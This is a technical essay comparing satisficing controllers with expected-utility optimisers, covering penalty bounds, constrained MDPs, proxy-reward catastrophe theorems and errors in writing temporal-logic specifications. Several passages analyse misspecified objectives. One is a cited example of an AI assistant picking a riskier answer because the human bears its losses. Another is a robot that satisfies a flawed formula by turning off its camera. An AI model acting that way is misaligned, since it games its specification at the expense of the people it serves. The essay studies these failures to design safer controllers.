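# Constraint-based satisficing controllers and expected-utility optimisers: what can be proved about each

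## Controllers, constraints and the kinds of guarantee

A controller, or policy, is a rule that picks a system's next action based on what the system has observed so far. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the program that steers a robot around a warehouse. Designers specify controllers in two broad ways. In the first, they assign a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and choose the controller with the highest probability-weighted average utility. This controller is an expected-utility optimiser. In the second, they set constraints, which are conditions the behaviour must meet, and a level of performance that counts as good enough, and they accept any controller that meets both. Accepting any option that meets a threshold, rather than looking for the best, is called satisficing.

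Optimisers have a mature theory, which dates from the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. We cannot determine whether a constraint-based satisficing controller can have guarantees comparable to an optimiser's until we specify what the proofs are about.

### Models, chance and opponents

A guarantee is a proved statement about a controller's behaviour. The proof holds within a world model, a mathematical description of the situations that can arise in the environment and what each action can lead to. Without a model, a designer can still discourage bad behaviour by penalising it during training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods for machines that learn by trial and error, says the main advantage of such "soft" constraints is that the agent learns about safety through experience, so nobody has to write down a model. However,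 the agent remains free to try every action, including unsafe ones.

The most common model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Once a designer fixes the controller, the model assigns a probability to every run, which is one execution from start to finish. The controller's expected utility is the sum, over all runs, of each run's probability times its utility.

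When the probabilities are unknown, or the designer doesn't want to rely on them, the environment can be modelled as an opponent. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) uses games in which two players move a token along the arrows of a graph, and whoever owns the current state chooses the next one. A strategy chooses a player's moves based on the history so far, and it is winning if that player wins whatever the other player does. The model is deliberately pessimistic, because a controller that wins against every possible behaviour also wins against the actual one. But this requirement can be too strict. If a person may step in front of a warehouse robot at any moment, no strategy that moves the robot is winning, even where a collision is very unlikely.

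Both kinds of model can be wrong. The roboticist Alan Mackworth treats the controller as a constraint solver coupled to its environment. In *Agents, Bodies, Constraints, Dynamics, and Evolution* (2009), he recalls that early AI researchers often failed to distinguish the agent's world model from the world. He thinks real robots will never have 100 percent guarantees, "but we do need within-epsilon guarantees." Users also want evidence that a guarantee's assumptions hold, and engineers call the guarantee and this evidence together assurance.

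Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts software that executes a policy fixed by its developer with agents that compose courses of action at run time, using tools and environments that nobody has completely modelled for the task. Many current AI agents are of the second kind, and the missing model makes it harder to prove what they will do. They still work within limits, such as their permissions and available actions, and a proof can at least cover those limits.

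### What satisficing means

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, aimed to replace the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one that has limited information and computing power. The classical chooser knows the possible outcomes of each action and their pay-offs, and picks the action with the best worst case or the highest expected pay-off. Simon simplified this by allowing only two pay-off values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His chooser first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set. If the search succeeds, "a satisfactory outcome is assured." Simon added that such an action is not guaranteed to exist.

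This is already a conditional guarantee in the modern sense. Computer scientists call a specification (the formal statement of constraints and thresholds) realisable if some controller can meet it whatever the environment does. Checking whether a specification is realisable is much of the work of building a controller.

Simon also allowed several thresholds at once. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept any job that meets them all, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. An optimiser needs those trade-offs, or some other complete ranking of the jobs.

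The 1955 paper had no name for the procedure. Simon introduced "satisficing" a year later, in a paper about an organism that feeds itself despite very limited cognitive capabilities (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022, *Satisficing*). Since then the word has covered at least three things that are easy to confuse.

Satisficing can mean a rule for stopping a search. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, imagines a diner walking down a cafeteria line. A satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser goes on to the end of the line, or stops when the chance of a better meal no longer justifies the effort of looking. The two may choose the same meal, but they stop for different reasons and need different information. Satisficing can shorten a search enormously. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations,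 and that searching for a clearly good move instead of the best one cut the lines examined to fewer than 100.

An optimiser can also use a threshold, so having one does not make an agent a satisficer. Simon's other example is a house seller who sets an acceptance price each day and takes the best offer above it. If the seller knows how offers are distributed, the acceptance price that maximises expected receipts equals the average sale price from waiting. Suppose that tomorrow is the last day and the best offer then is equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000. Waiting is worth $16,000 on average, so today the seller should accept anything above that. This optimiser behaves exactly like someone who has decided that $16,000 is enough, but the two arrive at the price differently. Simon observed that computing the optimal price takes nearly complete information about future offers, which the seller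 no longer needs once the price is set.

Satisficing can also mean that meeting the threshold is itself the goal, which is how Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi use the term. Their satisficing problem is to decide whether a player has a strategy that keeps the cost of every resulting play within a given bound. The corresponding optimisation problem is to find the lowest cost that the player can enforce. For example, if a robot has to finish its task within its battery life, any plan that does so is good enough, even if another plan would use less energy. Bansal and colleagues add that the plan that uses the least energy may fail at other things the user wants, such as doing tasks in a certain order.

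Philosophers have a standing objection to thresholds as goals. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing* (2015), grants that a seller may reasonably settle for $150,000 when a better offer would probably come later. But if a buyer writes down two offers, one of $150,000 and one of $160,000, taking the lower one is irrational, other things being equal, and "good enough" is no defence. The patient explanation is that the first seller also values time and peace of mind, and so is satisficing about money while maximising overall. For a controller the objection has force whenever the threshold leaves out something that the user wants more of. It has much less where the threshold marks a real limit, like a battery, and the leftover freedom goes to other goals. (Tenenbaum does defend satisficing in the end, for long projects with vague ends such as running a marathon one day, on grounds that do not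 depend on maximising anything.)

If an optimiser's utility is 1 for every outcome at or above the threshold and 0 for the rest, its expected utility is its probability of reaching the threshold. Artinger and colleagues classify such models as satisficing, but the machine will still try to raise that probability from 0.99 to 0.999, even if this causes harm or uses resources that the utility leaves out. To stop it, the designer has to put a threshold on the probability as well.

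Satisficing can also be a response to ignorance of probabilities. Simon's seller, who does not know the distribution of offers, starts high and adjusts as offers come in. Artinger and Gigerenzer found in 2016 that virtually all the dealers they studied in the online used-car market do something similar, holding a price for a fixed time and then cutting it. In a survey of the field, Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing is typically inferior to optimisation when the probabilities are known, but can do better when they are unknown or when the best option is too hard to compute. A recent version, robust satisficing, recommends the option that stays acceptable across the widest range of circumstances. *Tough enough?* (2022) raises the suspicion that this advice owes its appeal to probabilities after all. That seems to me only partly fair, because judging one range of circumstances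 "wider" than another requires some way of weighing them, but requiring an option to be acceptable in every circumstance on a stated list does not.

### Three routes through a warehouse

A small example helps distinguish the kinds of guarantee. A robot can take any of three routes, and people sometimes work in the aisles.

| Route | Deliveries an hour | Chance per run of entering an occupied aisle | At least 7 deliveries? | Risk at most 0.005? |
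|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| B | 8 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| C | 6 | 0 | no | yes |

The user wants at least 7 deliveries an hour and a risk of at most 0.005 per run. Route A is the fastest, but its risk is four times the limit. Route C carries no risk but falls one delivery an hour short. Among pure routes, where the robot goes the same way every time, only B meets both limits. A controller that picks its route at random can also meet them if the user reads both limits as averages. An expected-utility optimiser could not choose a route without also being given the number of deliveries worth giving up to avoid one entry into an occupied aisle.

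### Four forms of guarantee

The strictest guarantee covers every run. Constraints of this kind are common in engineering. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists minimum distances for robots and voltage limits in power grids, which the system must respect at each instant. In the warehouse, only route C is guaranteed in this way never to enter an occupied aisle. In models with chance, researchers usually ask for probability 1 instead. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires that the total cost of a run, with later costs discounted, stay below a threshold with probability 1. A probability-1 guarantee can be slightly weaker than one that covers every run. For example, a fair coin tossed forever comes up heads at some point with probability 1, although endless tails is still a possible run. In a model with finitely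 many runs, all of positive probability, the two requirements are equivalent.

Under a weaker guarantee, the constraints hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the user chooses. Route B meets this for δ = 0.005 on a single run, but if runs are independent, the chance of at least one entry over 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A user who wanted the 0.005 limit to hold for a whole shift could allow only five runs on route B per shift. The probability can also reflect limits in the designer's knowledge rather than chance events in the aisles. *GoSafe* (2021) proves that a robot experimenting with new control settings violates no safety constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that it starts from a set of safe settings and some further assumptions hold. Here δ allows for errors in the robot's estimates from noisy experiments.

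Many learning methods maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost, such as damage, within a limit, so they guarantee the limit only on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates how much the damage can vary between runs, using an MDP with two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a limit of 5 units of damage on every run, the best controller goes left five times and then right. With a limit of 5 on average, a controller that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step is also optimal and earns the same average reward, but it exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of runs and 10 units in about 13 percent. Both controllers satisfy the average limit, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that never exceeds 5.

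A bound on an average can imply a bound on a probability. If each step that the robot spends in an occupied aisle has a cost of one, then every run with an entry has a cost of at least one. An expected cost of at most 0.005 per run therefore means that the chance of any entry is at most 0.005. The converse fails, because a robot that enters with probability 0.004 and then stays for 100 steps has an expected cost of 0.4. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a suitable choice of cost can make the average constraint imply the probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probabilistic constraint with an average one, then tightens it by a margin large enough to preserve safety with probability 1 − δ up to a chosen time.

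Optimality is a different kind of guarantee because it compares the controller with its alternatives. A controller is optimal if no available controller has a higher expected utility. For a controller that is still learning, the usual substitute is a bound on regret, the total shortfall against a benchmark. Suppose only deliveries count, and a learner spends 100 hours on route B before settling on A. Its regret against the best route is 200 deliveries, but it has no shortfall against the user's threshold of 7 an hour.

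The question of whether satisficing controllers have guarantees "comparable" to those of optimisers combines several questions. A guarantee on every run implies one with probability 1 − δ for any δ, but neither limits how far the controller falls short of the best. Optimality does not guarantee that any given threshold is met, since the best meal in Schmidtz's cafeteria may still be bad. The table alone is enough to prove that A makes the most deliveries and that B keeps the risk below 0.005, and neither theorem is in any sense stronger than the other. The two designs can be compared when they face the same demand in the same world model over the same length of operation. For example, one can ask whether an optimiser can also keep the risk per run below 0.005, and what utilities its designer would have to write down to ensure this.

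## What an expected-utility optimiser can guarantee

To keep the warehouse robot's risk below 0.005 per run, the designer of an optimiser has to choose utilities under which the controller with the highest expected utility also meets that limit. Such utilities are consistent with utility theory, but the theory does not require the designer to choose them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Each of the three routes is a lottery in this sense, because a run on it may or may not take the robot into an occupied aisle. They imposed four conditions:

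- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, it ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still does after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery N.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit.

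The theorem applies to any coherent preferences. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, expected utility theory rules out some combinations of preferences but doesn't prescribe what an agent's ends should be. Thoma's example is a choice between a year on a boat and a year at home. The boat has a 0.5 probability of being seaworthy. The year on it has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has utility 100 either way. Sailing therefore has an expected utility of 110, so an optimiser sails, despite the even chance that the boat is unseaworthy. It would stay at home only if a year on an unseaworthy boat had a utility below 0.

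Preferences determine the ratios between differences in utility, such as the number of deliveries worth giving up to avoid one entry into an occupied aisle. The axioms allow any value for this ratio, including zero.

### The best controller in the model

A controller makes many decisions, and early ones affect which options exist later. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces the standard method for such problems to Richard Bellman's dynamic programming of 1957 and Ronald Howard's work on MDPs in 1960. The method works backwards from the end. Suppose a run lasts T steps and action a in state s earns utility r(s, a). Let Vₜ(s) be the highest expected utility obtainable from step t onwards, starting in s. Then V is zero after the last step, and before that

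Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation. Simon's house seller solves a small case of it, in which an offer of x today is worth the larger of x and the $16,000 the seller expects from waiting.

The guarantee follows by induction. At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest r. If no controller can earn more than Vₜ₊₁ from step t+1 onwards, then any action at step t, however the controller continues, earns at most the expression in brackets, which is at most Vₜ. A controller that always takes the maximising action earns exactly Vₜ, so no controller in the model does better, even one that remembers the whole run or chooses at random.

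If utility is the number of deliveries, this result certifies route A regardless of its risk. The result also requires exact values, because an optimiser using noisy estimates tends to choose options it has overestimated.

### A price on each violation

The simplest way to make an optimiser respect a constraint is to charge it for violations. Let it maximise E[U] − M·P(violation), where U is the original utility and M is a penalty. Suppose some available controller has violation probability p₀ and expected utility E₀, and write p* and E* for the same quantities under the optimiser's choice. The choice scores at least as well as the alternative, so

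E* − M·p* ≥ E₀ − M·p₀, and therefore

p* ≤ p₀ + (E* − E₀)/M ≤ p₀ + ΔU/M,

where ΔU is the range of expected utility across all controllers. This is a real safety guarantee for an expected-utility optimiser. If the optimiser falls short of the best score by up to ε, the bound becomes p₀ + (ΔU + ε)/M.

In the warehouse, expected deliveries range from 6 to 10 an hour, so ΔU is 4, and route C has p₀ = 0. A penalty of 800 deliveries per entry therefore guarantees a risk of at most 0.005. The bound is cautious, as the scores of the routes (deliveries minus M times the risk) make clear:

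| Penalty M | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 | 7.95 | 6 | A |
| 800 | −6.0 | 7.2 | 6 | B |
| 3,000 | −50.0 | 5.0 | 6 | C |

Route B beats route A when 0.019·M exceeds 2, which means a penalty M above about 105, and it beats route C until M reaches 2,000. Between those values, the optimiser chooses B, the only route that meets both of the user's limits. At higher penalties it chooses C, which is safer than the user asked for but falls short of the minimum of 7 deliveries.

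*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound for MDPs with a limit c on the total cost of a run. The state may not record the cost so far, so the paper adds this running total to the state, which makes the Bellman equation apply again. It then subtracts λ times the total cost from the reward of every run that exceeds the limit. Let Ψ* be the best expected reward without the limit, and Ψ̄ the best among controllers that never exceed it. If λ is at least (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(αc), every controller that is optimal for the penalised reward exceeds the limit with probability at most α. With Ψ* = 10, Ψ̄ = 6, c = 1 and α = 0.005, this threshold is again 800.

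Another theorem shows that, with a slightly different penalty, the optimal controller for each λ is the best one available at some level of risk. But users usually start with a risk level, and the theorem does not give the penalty that corresponds to it.

A finite penalty can enforce an absolute ban if the model is finite. The smallest positive risk among the three routes is 0.001, so once M exceeds 4,000 the bound falls below 0.001 and only route C remains. For smooth penalty functions, which grow gradually as a limit is exceeded, *CSPO* (2026) notes that the coefficient typically must be infinite to match the constrained problem exactly. Large coefficients also make learning noisier and can make the controller too cautious.

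The weight a designer gives a penalty may also be a poor guide to its effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which an agent had to reach a goal, with penalties for visiting lava and for battery use. When the researchers combined rewards and penalties into a single score, even a lava weight of 0.01, the smallest they tried above zero, cut visits to lava almost to the minimum, with or without a battery penalty. Combining the "advantages" instead (measures of how much better each attempt did than the others) made the agent more responsive to the weights and more successful at reaching the goal. The Bellman guarantee does not cover such effects, because they come from the training algorithm rather than from the utility.

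### A limit on the average

The designer can also keep the limit as a constraint and solve for the penalty weight. A constrained MDP has a reward to maximise and one or more other quantities whose expected totals must stay within stated limits. Eitan Altman developed much of the theory. The main technique is to choose how often the controller takes each action in each state, rather than choosing the controller directly.

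Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the controller takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out the resulting linear programme, which for a single cost c with limit d is equivalent to the following:

- maximise Σ r(s, a)·ρ(s, a)
- subject to Σ c(s, a)·ρ(s, a) ≤ d
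- and, for every state s′, Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·ρ(s, a), with all ρ ≥ 0.

Here β(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′. The last line requires that the controller act in a state only as often as it arrives there. After solving the programme, the designer recovers the controller by dividing ρ(s, a) by its total over all actions in s, which gives the probability of choosing a in s.

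The warehouse example has a single decision, so the frequencies are the shares of runs on each route. The programme maximises 10x_A + 8x_B + 6x_C, subject to 0.02x_A + 0.001x_B ≤ 0.005 and shares that add up to 1. In the best solution, the robot takes A on 21 percent of runs and B on the rest, making 8.42 deliveries an hour at a risk of exactly 0.005.

Each limit in such a programme has a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit loosens. Here it is 2/0.019, or about 105 deliveries per unit of risk, which is also the penalty at which a penalised optimiser switches from A to B. The multiplier also gives a short proof that the solution is optimal. The table of routes shows that deliveries on every route are at most 7.895 + 105.26 × risk. The same inequality holds for any mixture of routes, so a controller with a risk of at most 0.005 can make at most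 8.42 deliveries. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the original programme and the dual programme, which solves for the multipliers, have the same optimal value under suitable conditions.

Knowing the right penalty is still not enough to recover the controller. At a penalty of 105.26, routes A and B have the same score, so an optimiser may choose either of them or any mixture, including always choosing A, which carries four times the permitted risk. At any other penalty it never chooses the 21 percent mixture. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) call the belief that a fixed weighted sum solves the constrained problem "the scalarization fallacy". An ordinary MDP always has an optimal controller that doesn't randomise, but *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the search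 in a constrained MDP has to include controllers that do. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example whose optimal controller must randomise with probability 2/3, so dynamic programming on a fixed weighted sum can return a suboptimal controller.

Learning algorithms often adjust the price during training, raising it when costs exceed the limit and lowering it when they don't. For the standard methods, the guarantee covers the average of all the controllers produced during training, and the last controller may be far from that average. In the warehouse, such a learner could keep switching between A and B and stop on A. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit and found that, within a single training run, it alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. They prove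 that a modified method, in which the updates to both controller and price also use the previous step, converges to a solution of the linear programme, but their evidence for neural networks is experimental.

Even the exact solution meets the limit only on average, so a user who wants the limit to apply to whichever route the robot takes should choose B instead of the mixture.

### What each design asks of the user

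Among pure routes, an optimiser with a penalty of 800 and a satisficer with limits of 7 deliveries and 0.005 risk both choose B. They have the same guarantees, because guarantees depend on the controller, not on the reasoning that produced it. They differ in what the user has to know and what happens when the options change.

To set the penalty, the user has to know how many deliveries an entry is worth, or at least know the range of expected utility and have a controller that is already safe enough. To set the limit, the user has to know the acceptable risk, and the solver works out the corresponding penalty. Both designs need a definition of a violation and correct probabilities.

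Suppose a faster robot could make 30 deliveries an hour on route A at the same risk of 0.02. With a penalty of 800, A now scores 14 and B still scores 7.2, so the optimiser switches to A and breaks the limit. The bound still holds, but the range of expected utility has grown from 4 to 24, so a guarantee based on route C now needs a penalty of 4,800. The satisficer stays with B. The better response depends on what the user meant. If the packages are urgent medicines, 22 more deliveries an hour may justify the extra risk, and a fixed limit is wasteful. If the limit protects people who gain nothing from the deliveries, the satisficer's response is better, because the optimiser trades their safety for more deliveries.

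Limits can also be impossible to meet. To guarantee that an optimal controller exists, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) assumes that some controller satisfies all the constraints. A user who sets limits of zero risk and 7 deliveries an hour will learn that no route meets both, whereas an optimiser with a penalty will return some route however large the penalty is.

Maximising the probability of reaching a threshold is expected-utility maximisation, though if success depends on a total over the whole run, the state must include the running total. Accepting any controller that succeeds with probability at least 0.99 is not expected-utility maximisation if the agent is indifferent between success probabilities of, say, 0.992 and 0.999. Expected utility is linear in the success probability, so it can be equal at two different values only if success and failure have the same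 utility, in which case the agent would be just as satisfied with a probability of 0.5.

Maximising within a risk limit can also conflict with the axioms. A user who ranks options within the 0.005 limit by deliveries, and puts every other option below them, prefers B to A. But if the robot takes route C on 80 percent of runs and either A or B on the rest, both mixtures are within the limit. The mixture with A makes 6.8 deliveries an hour and the mixture with B makes 6.4, so the user prefers the one with A. This reversal violates independence, and no utility function on outcomes can reproduce the user's ranking of all the options, even though many penalties reproduce the choice of B from the original three. Whether the violation makes an agent irrational or exploitable is a separate dispute.

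### Utilities that leave something out

All these guarantees concern the utility the designer wrote down. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, wanted the description of an outcome to cover everything that might happen to the person. Thoma observes that descriptions this complete make real decision problems enormous, so people solve smaller ones and hope the answer carries over.

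*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI assistant's optimal choice is worse for the human it serves. The assistant receives a reward of 10 for a satisfied human, −20 for a dissatisfied one and −100 for a very dissatisfied one. A moderate answer satisfies the human with probability 0.9 and otherwise dissatisfies them, for an expected reward of 7. A very detailed answer satisfies them with probability 0.95 but otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied, for an expected reward of 4.5. The conversation ends if the human's accumulated satisfaction, currently 10, reaches zero, so the assistant can never lose more than 10, and the human bears the rest of any loss. With one answer left, this truncation makes the assistant's expected reward 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so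 it gives the detailed answer.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how harmful such omissions can become as optimisers grow more capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a designer whose true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a fixed proxy reward. The agent then learns exactly which policies lead to which outcomes and maximises the expected proxy reward. Both rewards are "consequentialist" in that they depend only on outcomes.

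The paper defines catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot following such a policy might fall over and lie still. The second, V̄, is the best expected true reward from competently maximising a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. The paper assumes that V̄ is at least 0 and is intended for cases where V̄ is far below V₀. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second benchmark.

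The first theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are independent of which outcome distributions the agent can bring about. If the agent achieves an expected true reward of at least V†, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. The bound grows as particular outcomes become harder to bring about, because the designer has to specify more alternatives in case the first safe outcome is out of reach.

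Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes to specify, and that a designer might need to list millions or billions of them. The formula gives far smaller numbers unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 0.3 megabytes. The result also depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which learning that one blackout is bad teaches the agent nothing about other blackouts. A second theorem covers outcomes in known groups that share the same reward, and replaces p with the chance of reaching a group. If one group is "no blackout" and a capable agent can almost always reach it, the bound shrinks to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would not help much in practice, but they assume that outcomes in a group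 are attainable or unattainable together.

Their third theorem concerns limited optimisation. If there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and the best uninformed policies do not all have the same true value, then some proxy with arbitrarily little information beats V₀ at some strength of optimisation. The agent in this theorem is penalised for moving away from the uninformed policies. A threshold alone would not give the same protection, because the proof of the first theorem also applies to any rule that chooses only by the proxy and the attainable distributions of outcomes. The theorems do not cover the case where the designer can correct the proxy as the agent acts.

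Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask when a proxy can pass a test of accuracy and still be disastrous. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly drives expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting distribution and whatever the method of optimisation. Their results cover three settings:

- In a finite world where values lie between 0 and 1, humans rate no state a perfect 1 and they do not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when the test allows at least one wrong state. If humans rate k states as perfect and use at least three different values, the test must allow k + 1 errors.
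- In a continuous world, [0, 1]ⁿ, with continuous value functions that reach both 0 and 1, a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small the permitted error and the permitted probability of exceeding it. The proof adds a very thin spike to the true value function at its worst point.
- If value increases with each of several attributes, and the feasible combinations are bounded, a proxy may increase with all the same attributes and still weigh them differently. Some such proxy drives human value to η or below exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, has a value of at most η.

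The third result concerns a badly chosen penalty. If entering an occupied aisle is really as bad as losing 300 deliveries, the three routes are worth 4, 7.7 and 6 deliveries respectively. All three are on the frontier, and an optimiser with a penalty below 105 chooses the first, which is the worst, although its utility function includes both deliveries and safety.

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say this too, and add that the proxy with the spike is not natural. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces, which their model does not include.

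In the railway example, an agent sets two switches for two trains. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The proxy matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash. A maximiser of the proxy therefore causes the crash every time. A satisficer that picks uniformly at random among settings with a proxy value of at least 0.6 causes it one time in three. A hard constraint against turning both trains prevents the crash under either design, provided that the designers foresaw the need to include it.

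## How users state constraints, and how the statements go wrong

In the railway example, one hard constraint prevents the crash under either design, but someone has to write that constraint as a formula. Users describe what they want in ordinary sentences, and the software that builds or checks a controller works only from formulas. If the formula differs from what the user meant, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't show that the controller does what the user wanted.

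### Three instructions in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for conditions over time. The designer first chooses a set of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the dock". Every run then produces a sequence showing which propositions hold at each step, and an LTL formula is either true or false of the whole sequence. Three instructions for the warehouse robot might become:

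| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never be in an occupied aisle. | □¬occupied |
| Deliver the parcel, then return to the dock. | ◇(deliver ∧ ◇dock) |
| If you see a person, stop until the aisle is clear. | □(seen → ○(stopped U clear)) |

The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". The others concern time:

- □p (always): p holds now and at every later step.
- ◇p (eventually): p holds now or at some later step.
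- ○p (next): p holds at the next step.
- p U q (until): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

In the second formula, the inner ◇ counts from the moment of delivery, so an earlier visit to the dock is not enough.

The third formula is a bad translation, although it follows its sentence almost word for word. If the robot switches off its camera, "seen" is never true, and an if-then statement with a false condition is true whatever the robot does. Software that checks the controller against the formula would accept this robot even if it drove into people.

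The "until" makes matters worse because it requires the aisle to become clear at some point, but a person might stay there and the robot can't make them leave. A controller that has to satisfy the formula whatever people do must therefore avoid ever seeing anyone, which is easiest if it doesn't look. A better translation is □(person → ○(stopped W clear)), where "person" is true whenever someone is in the robot's aisle, seen or not, and W is the "weak until", which also allows the robot to stay stopped forever. The robot then needs a way to find out whether anyone is there.

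### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, report that their project began when a roboticist introducing LTL at a talk made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They then tested two classes of students taking a university logic course (57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. The students got 23 to 24 percent of answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and 47 percent wrong when translating English into formulas. The researchers got 15 percent and 28 percent wrong, respectively.

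The most common writing error was a missing "always". Without its "always" (□), the third warehouse formula applies only to the first step, so a robot that sees nobody when it starts never has to stop for anyone. Many readers also took "until" to mean "weak until", including about half of the larger class, 9 of the 11 students in the smaller one and two of the researchers.

An auditor has a harder task than a translator, because the auditor must judge whether every behaviour that a specification allows is acceptable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on this task, some of them trained in formal methods. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical values and time limits. Participants judged whether each specification guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. They were right 45 percent of the time on average.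 Half of the specifications did guarantee a win, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants tended to approve specifications, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy, but presenting the specification as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

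Breaking long formulas into a hierarchy of short ones may make them quicker to read. In a small survey in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), people took 47 seconds on average to answer questions about hierarchical formulas and 78 seconds for standard ones. But the survey excluded respondents with low accuracy, so we can't tell from these times whether a hierarchy prevents mistakes.

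### Templates and machine translation

Users can fill in templates instead of writing formulas, and catalogues such as *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) collect common patterns. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) automates the process with a small classifier, a model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Given an instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2, the classifier detects whether it contains a "visit" or an "avoid", and which place belongs to each. A fixed rule then produces ◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2. On a benchmark about a mine rover, the most accurate fine-tuned language model tested made 3.6 times as many errors as the paper's translators. The system is also small enough to run on board a robot.

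A translator that uses a catalogue of patterns always outputs a well-formed formula, but the catalogue covers only the patterns its designers anticipated. Schön and colleagues give the example of a robot that must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4 whenever it is at street 5. This instruction puts one pattern inside another, and a catalogue can't list every such combination. If the right pattern is missing, the user may get a well-formed formula that leaves out part of the instruction. For nested instructions, they built a second translator that chooses the formula's symbols one level at a time, starting with the outermost. It can express far more, but a mistake at an outer level affects every level inside it.

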